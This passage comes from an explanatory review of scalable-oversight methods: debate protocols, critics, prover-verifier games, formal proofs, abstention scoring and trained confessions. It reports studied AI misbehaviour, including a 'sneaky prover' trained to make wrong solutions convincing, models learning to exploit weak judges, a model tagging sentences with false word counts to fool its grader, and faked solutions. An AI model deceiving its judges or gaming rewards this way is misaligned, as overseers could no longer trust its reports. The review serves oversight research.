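4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original question. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover earns a reward in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
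5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with larger rewards each time.
6. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover is rewarded if the estimator's probability was off in the direction it named.

The estimator's total is always the negative of the prover's.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These probabilities are consistent because the one false subclaim is enough to make the main claim fail. The prover then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time out of ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average the prover gains nothing,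 so the estimator can resist the argument without knowing which subclaim is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An estimator that uses not much more computation than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell from the true ones. This limits what a dishonest prover can gain.

However, the estimator can do the same to an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and the estimator still gives the main claim 0% and each subclaim 90%. It is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, so the prover gains only 0.1. If each subclaim has ten subclaims of its own, the error on each of those shrinks to one percentage point.

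Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this weakness with a number, ρ. If each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability can be off by at most ρ × ε. For an argument that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10. They contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. To overturn that conclusion, the estimator has to underestimate each favourable study's probability by 25 points, so ρ is only 4 and an honest prover can point to a much larger error.

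An honest prover can guarantee itself an average reward of at least

1 / ρ^(*d* + 1)

where *d* is the number of times it splits a claim. With two splits, that is 1/64 if ρ is 4, but 1/1,000 if ρ is 10. A laboratory would have to choose ρ in advance, and the guarantee covers only arguments at least that stable. The protocol may reject a correct answer if every argument for it is less stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. In terms of the judge's dilemma, they choose to penalise some correct answers in order not to reward obfuscation.

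The prover needs only one stable argument for an answer, and training should encourage it to find one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an online summary of the work, explains that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer. For the carry answer, a prover could cite the total that the user saw, the documentation for 32-bit numbers and a trial on a shorter list of readings. If one of these proved worthless, the others would still support the answer. A claim that a large program contains no bugs is much harder to support this way, because one bad line would make it false.

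In the discussion below that summary, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it solved her original examples. She had never doubted that a protocol could be safe if it ignored any argument that might be obfuscated. For her, the hard part was accepting the honest ones among them, and the stability condition excluded any argument that needs all its steps to be correct. Irving agreed with much of her assessment. Barnes was responding to the first version of the paper, whose main theorem had an error in the definition of stability. A revision from July 2026 corrects this and lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each step, but arguments that need every step to be correct are still the worst case.

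The proof also assumes that the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim it uses, and that both models have similar knowledge. If the prover could hide something that the estimator couldn't work out, the estimator might not be able to defend itself. When another commenter asked about human judges who are biased in a consistent direction, Irving replied that such bias can break the scheme, though some protocols may withstand certain kinds of it. That matters for the contractors, because they all misread the same line of code. Nobody seems to have trained a model with this protocol yet.

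### Early experiments with model judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when models argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. The advantage was smaller when the judge could read the story, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting it.

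Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic, usually with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

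The second kind of experiment is closer to the sensor question, where the contractor can see both answers in full but can't tell which is correct.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. Both then argued their positions for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer argued alone.

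The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last column covers a reviewed set of cases where the judge's verdict was right, and shows how often the judge worked something out for itself instead of just repeating what the debaters said.

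| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
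| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, it cut the false-acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the false-rejection rate roughly the same. This would raise Youden's *J* by about 0.07 to 0.10. The paper argues that reducing false acceptances is better because false rejections only withhold reward, though in GRPO and in comparisons false rejections also make correct answers less likely.

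The results for one pair are more hopeful for correct answers. Opus 4.5 was too strict when it saw only the solution, and the largest change in its verdicts with debate was that it accepted more correct solutions. The effect of debate on each kind of error may therefore depend on which kind the judge makes without help.

Debate helped only in the pairs where the critic was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was hardly any better than the judge or slightly worse, and the judge did less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. All five pairs had a model that was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage isn't enough for debate to help.

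A single critique gave almost all the benefit of the full debate. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its verdicts matched those from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, so the proposer's later defence rarely changed the verdict. This is only weak evidence against adding a defender, because these critics seldom raised false objections and correct solutions therefore rarely needed defending. A critic rewarded for getting answers rejected, as in a zero-sum debate, would probably raise more false objections for the defender to answer.

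In the successful pairs, the judge's score after a critique was within three points of the critic's. A laboratory could get labels of about the same quality by asking the critic directly, if it trusted the critic. If a critic began to object falsely to one kind of correct answer, a judge that followed it this closely might well reject those answers too.

There were only five pairs, and the successful ones were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of the pattern. The gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the benefit, at least for code, because adding a second consultant that also argued for its own solution didn't close the gap with debate.

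### People judging unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues published a study with human judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each participant picked the statement that seemed correct, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

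The study had 507 participants, divided among several kinds of help. These are the results for people who judged alone:

| Kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the group was small. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so chance could explain some of the rise. By a rough calculation, its final accuracy was not significantly higher than the consultancy group's. The result is encouraging, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate.

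Carro and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their further claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Final accuracy was 58.4% (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), which could easily be chance (*p* = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The difference from the main debate group is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so the similar final accuracy they point out doesn't show that the groups are alike.

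Averaging several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones produced the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Confidence after a debate was a useful guide to accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

The results for model judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly only when the researchers had instructed them to hold particular beliefs about the subject. The larger models also answered most questions correctly beforehand, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

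A debate can strengthen a judge's mistaken belief. When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the subject, its accuracy as a judge fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate. When they gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. If reading both sides makes a judge surer of what it already thought, debate would give little protection to an answer the judge was inclined to reject.

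### Letting the two models agree

In a debate, a model has to keep defending its answer even if the other side convinces it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that lets models switch answers. Two models first answer a question independently. Each then reads the other's argument, looks for the point on which they disagree (the crux), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

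Jiang and colleagues used expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 cases where the two models disagreed and one of them was correct. For comparison, the judge also saw either a debate with fixed positions or two arguments written independently. The table gives the average accuracy of the judges' final answers, except in the last row.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
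|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and model pair. Overall, debate did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random, and it did worse than showing the judge two separate arguments. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which are much weaker than the successful judges in the proposer-critic experiment and may not have been able to check what the debaters said. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the debaters, debate was the better method for stronger judges.

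The collaborative method helps weak judges mainly by leaving them little to decide. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. So when the judge got a question wrong, the model that had the correct answer had usually abandoned it. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, judges were right less than 40% of the time after reading a discussion between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with more than 56% after reading the two models' independent arguments.

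The overall result is less impressive when compared with the last row of the table. Always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have scored 64.6%, without any discussion or judge. This requires knowing which model is stronger on that kind of question, but a laboratory could find out by testing both models on questions with known answers.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models honestly seek the correct answer. Training could easily break that assumption. If two copies of the model being trained were rewarded when the judge accepted their agreed answer, and the judge accepted nearly every agreement, they would earn the reward by agreeing quickly, whether or not they were right. Debate at least gives one of them a reason to object.

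None of these three 2026 studies trained a model on the verdicts, but Carro and colleagues mention some experiments that did train with debate. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against each other. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as the judge, and the trained models became better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

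## Making correct answers easier to check and scoring the rest

Critiques and debate help a judge assess an answer the model has already written. A laboratory can also train the model to write answers the judge can check unaided, or change the reward for answers the judge can't check.

### Training a model against a small verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They wanted to see whether this would also make the solutions easier for people to check.

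The larger model, the prover, has two roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. The helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that convinces the smaller model, the verifier. The sneaky prover tries to convince the verifier with a wrong one. Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds.
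2. The prover writes solutions in both roles, and reinforcement learning rewards it according to the verifier's score and the problem's known answer.

The sneaky prover's most convincing wrong answers then become training examples for the next verifier. Both models start each round from their original state, so only the verifier's examples change between rounds.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem, written in the same role. A solution that scores below average gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution that scores above average gets the difference as its reward if it suits the prover's role, and minus the difference if it doesn't. For example, if the helpful prover writes two correct solutions, and the verifier scores one 0.8 above the average and the other 0.8 below, the first gets 0.8 and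 the second gets −1.

This training therefore penalises some correct solutions on purpose, because they are hard to check. That is much less harmful than the contractor's false rejection of the carry answer. A convincing wrong solution also loses reward here, so the helpful prover can only gain by writing a correct solution more clearly. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a gentler scheme, which rewarded every correct solution from the helpful prover with its verifier score, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers soon wrote in different styles, which let the verifier recognise the style instead of looking for mistakes.

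The sneaky prover's early solutions were often nonsense. Later ones were mostly sound, with one small flaw. In one example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and rounds up to four gallons, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. Later verifiers were harder to fool, and the sneaky prover needed more training to do it.

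### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover for correctness alone. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right.

In the human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and gave about 16,000 verdicts. They judged solutions from the prover trained only for correctness more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the starting model. With the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate each round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than that model did.

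People also seemed to find the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later rounds. That result is less reliable, because it comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have improved with practice or grown tired.

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the two accuracies as about 60% and 80%, so the tax was about 20 percentage points.

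The verifier also had to be the right size. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these runs. But a laboratory can choose its verifier more freely than its human judges, and a very capable model may be so far ahead of people that no verifier of any size could substitute for them.

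All the problems were easy and had known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained this way on many subjects would also write clearly even when nobody knows the answer, but they didn't test this.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a clear explanation. Kim and Lee tried this by first training a solver for correctness alone and then leaving it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's working so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator again tried to make wrong answers convincing. It received the correct answer so that it could avoid that answer without having to solve the problem.

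| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The ordinary prover appears to lose much more accuracy, but Kim and Lee point out that it could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap. The models were also much weaker than OpenAI's.

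The larger gap in the evidence is that Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They found that the translations became shorter and better structured, but a neat explanation isn't necessarily easier to check. The translator must also keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. If the translator learned to make wrong answers look convincing too, people would accept more of them.

For the carry answer, a good translator might replace the page of explanation with the worked addition from the imagined debate. The contractor would then see that calculation from the start, instead of only after the answer was attacked, as in the debate.

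### Proofs that a computer can check

Some correct answers can't be made simple, but a computer may still be able to check them. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies every step. Nobody has to follow the proof, so it can be as long and strange as necessary.

OpenAI's recent mathematics shows the difference this makes. In February 2026 the company published attempts at ten research problems in ordinary mathematical prose. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August the company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports progress on problems that had been open for at least ten years. The manuscript is 249 pages long, but Quartz (2026) reports that all ten proofs also exist in Lean. None of the Lean proofs contains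 a "sorry", which marks a step as unproved.

Only some of the manuscripts in OpenAI's much larger mathematics collection from October 2026 have formal proofs, so readers of the others still depend on experts. Rewarding only formal proofs would penalise every correct proof that the model couldn't formalise. But if a laboratory also rewarded proofs that looked right to a reader, the model could again earn reward for persuasive mistakes.

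A formal proof also requires people to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A model could prove in Lean that the carry answer keeps the error in a sum below some limit. The contractor wouldn't have to understand the proof, but someone would have to confirm that the theorem describes the user's chip and program. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement.

### When the judge cannot tell

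Some answers will stay hard to check whatever form they take. A judge who has to pass or fail them can only guess, so a laboratory might let her answer "cannot tell". It would then have to decide how to score the answers that get that verdict.

Suppose the contractors grade the two answers to the sensor question separately. For the correct carry answer, 20% approve, 10% reject and 70% choose "cannot tell". For the rounding answer, 45% approve, 35% reject and 20% choose "cannot tell". These figures are invented. The last row of the table assumes that the numerical analyst is always right.

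| What happens to "cannot tell" | Average reward, carry answer | Average reward, rounding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Dropped from training | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Goes to the analyst | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Counting "unsure" as wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, gives human judges no real third choice, and the model learns to avoid correct answers that the judges can't follow.

**Dropping it** puts the carry answer slightly ahead, because most of the contractors who reached a verdict on it were right. But the model learns nothing from dropped answers, so if every contractor chose "cannot tell", its behaviour wouldn't change. A reward model would still score such answers when the model wrote them, based on the answers that people did judge. If short, familiar fixes usually win among those, the carry answer could lose even though nobody had rejected it.

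**Sending it to the analyst** works best but takes the most time, since she would have to read 70% of the carry answers. If she only has time for one in ten of these, the laboratory can pick them at random and count each of her verdicts ten times. This keeps the average reward the same but makes the reward noisier. Shao and colleagues combined dropping with expert review when they labelled mathematical proofs, and the routing systems described earlier use a model's confidence to make a similar decision.

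A fourth possibility is partial credit for answers the judge cannot assess, but this rewards obscurity. Suppose a verdict of "cannot tell" earns half a point, and the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. A clear answer that the judge can check earns 0.3 points on average, while one too vague or complicated to check earns 0.5. The model would learn to be obscure whenever its chance of being right was below 50%.

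Dropping the verdict has a weaker version of the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a hard question, and the judge approves one, rejects five and can't tell about two. If the laboratory drops those two and trains with the simpler version of GRPO, the average reward of the other six is 0.17, so each rejected answer scores −0.17 and the dropped answers aren't penalised. When the model can't solve a problem, training therefore favours an uncheckable answer over a clearly wrong one. Review by the analyst removes this advantage, provided that the model can't predict which answers will escape her.

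All three rules also depend on the contractor realising that she can't tell. Suppose most contractors trust their school algebra, so that 60% reject the carry answer and only 20% choose "cannot tell". The carry answer's average reward is then 0.20, 0.25 or 0.40 under the three rules, and the rounding answer scores higher under each. There is some reason to expect such overconfidence, because in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched GPT-4's wrong answers became more confident in them.

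### Making wrong guesses costly

A model may also be able to detect when its answer is uncertain, and a laboratory could reward it for saying so, but most tests don't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On these tests, guessing never scores lower than saying "I don't know", and it scores higher when the guess is right.

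Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, *t*, to the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should say that it doesn't know. (The paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the model should answer whenever it is more than 67% sure.)

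Stating the threshold matters because no single penalty is right for every question. A wrong guess about a film does less harm than one about a drug dose. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can adapt to different thresholds, and a tester can compare its behaviour at each.

Models rarely show this restraint at present. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so answers that expressed doubt were more likely to be wrong than those that didn't. But 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were also wrong, and a judge who relied on expressions of doubt to find mistakes would do little better than chance.

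The main objection to using the penalty as a training reward is that the grader has to know which answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues designed it for benchmarks, which come with an answer key. Human judges don't have one, and the penalty lowers the reward for correct answers they mistakenly reject. In the earlier example, 35% of contractors approved the carry answer and 55% approved the rounding answer. The table shows the average reward at three thresholds.

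| Threshold | Carry answer | Rounding answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1.60 | −0.80 | 0 |

At the highest threshold, the model learns to say "I don't know" even if it is certain that the carry answer is correct. That is better than teaching it the wrong answer, but it still doesn't give the right one. The threshold in effect applies to the chance that a judge will approve the answer, which is a poor substitute for the chance that the answer is correct if it is hard to check.

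### Crediting the judge with what she believed

A laboratory could reinterpret a verdict instead of changing the reward given for it. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so people approved. Ordinary training treats this as approval of a hand hovering in front of a ball.

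Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the judge thought she saw. They describe each attempt by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and assume that the judge gives each feature a fixed value. The two quantities that matter are then

judge's score = sum of (how far she believes each feature is present × its value to her)

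true worth = sum of (how far each feature is really present × its value to her)

Suppose she gives the video a 10 because she believes the hand grasped the ball. If the laboratory knows she believed this, it can work out that a grasp is worth 10. The hand didn't grasp anything, so this attempt is worth 0. Similarly, if the contractor marks the carry answer down because she thinks it contains a pointless line, the laboratory can conclude that she dislikes pointless lines. The carry answer doesn't contain one, so it loses no points.

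Her scores don't always contain enough information for this. If she always believes that a hand which has grasped the ball has also lifted it, a score of 10 gives the value of the two features together but not of each one. The laboratory can't tell whether a grasp without a lift is worth 0, 10 or something in between. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when her beliefs vary enough between the things she judges. Specifically, adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes in must be enough to produce the real combination in every attempt.

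Lang and colleagues' earlier version of this idea required a probability for every sequence of events the judge might imagine. Using features is more realistic, and Lang and Forré also show that the laboratory can use a larger set of features instead of the judge's exact list, as long as that set can express hers and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest looking for such a set inside a large language model, whose internal activity may already represent many human concepts.

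The idea is still only theoretical, and it has a serious limitation for hard-to-check answers because the laboratory has to know which features are really present. A simulator can show whether a robot hand touched a ball, but for a mathematical proof the feature that matters is whether it is correct. If the laboratory knew that, it would hardly need the judge. The method is more useful when people are mistaken about what happened but someone else can find out than when nobody can tell whether the answer is right.

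### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

A laboratory may know that its judges make systematic errors without knowing where. *Can we trust the judge* suggests measuring judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells two things apart from how readily she says yes. This would help correct for a contractor who is merely strict, but it would help less with the contractors in the sensor example, who approve the wrong answer more often than the correct one. Making them stricter or more lenient wouldn't reverse that.

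*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from Irving's team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a form of debate that tolerates some of these errors. It assumes the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, say 1%. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to defeat her. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to 1% of all the questions the judge could be asked. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever 1% of the judge's answers are wrong.

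This prevents a wrong answer from winning just because it relies on one of the judge's blind spots. Suppose Alice defends the rounding answer, and her case depends on the contractor's belief that the strange line always comes to zero. Bob can overrule the contractor on that point. But he can also overrule the contractor when she is right, so a correct answer that depends on a single judgement loses as well. To win, the carry answer would need several independent arguments, too many for Bob to attack within his limit. Like the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, the protocol rejects some correct answers to keep wrong ones from winning.

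The harder problem is that debaters don't ask the questions people normally meet. Even if people are wrong about only 1% of those normal questions, debaters could learn to steer every debate towards strange questions within that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts something similar when AI agents do safety research, because training tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. A laboratory can see which questions its trained debaters ask, but it still has to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

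Bob also has to be consistent about which questions he overrules the judge on, so that he can't decide this in the middle of an argument. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking this copy, afresh each time, whether to overrule the judge on a given question. The laboratory can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it stays within the limit. But the copy would have to foresee a great many arguments.

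A commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. According to the reply, a laboratory could have teams of experts spend much longer on a sample of the questions, or it could raise the permitted share until the debates stop producing useful results, then lower it a little. The second option, described in the reply as one that "isn't amazing", sets the limit by whether the debates are still useful, not by how often judges are wrong.

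The same commenter doubted that many true statements would survive. If Bob picks his 1% after hearing the question, he might be able to overrule every judgement relevant to it, since those judgements cover a tiny share of all possible questions. Alice would then lose even when she was right, unless she could prove her case without the judge.

### Separately rewarded confessions

A model that has fooled the judge could still be useful if it admitted this afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do so. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists everything the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the answer's reward,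 so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

The model could also try to fool the judge of its confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually be easier. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of faking a solution. Faking is the better way to earn the answer's reward, but once the model has done it, it can confess by pointing to the trick. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge can confirm it more than half the time.

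OpenAI tested this with a weak model as the judge of both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting these failures, but the confessions became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures. The judge could easily check a confession that pointed to a specific sentence.

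Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases where it behaved well in the total. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI trained the model on a fairly small scale and calls the work a proof of concept.

The method worked less well when the model failed to detect that it had done something wrong. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to this kind of confusion. A model that judged the rounding answer correct, for example, would not report it as a problem. Barak and colleagues add that a model may report honestly on the requirements on its list but omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

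Confessions also don't directly help a correct answer that the judge has rejected, because they don't affect its reward. A laboratory might use them to help such answers, for instance by sending an answer to the analyst whenever the contractor rejects it and the model reports that it is sound. But the model would then have a reason to claim that every rejected answer was sound, because its confession could change the answer's reward.

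The judge of the confession may also share the contractor's mistake. If it treats the strange line in the carry answer as redundant, it will mark an honest report of a correct answer as dishonest. The model could then get a higher reward by confessing to a flaw that isn't there. OpenAI's word-count test doesn't cover this case, because a judge that can't count 18 words on its own can still count them when the model's output shows where to look.
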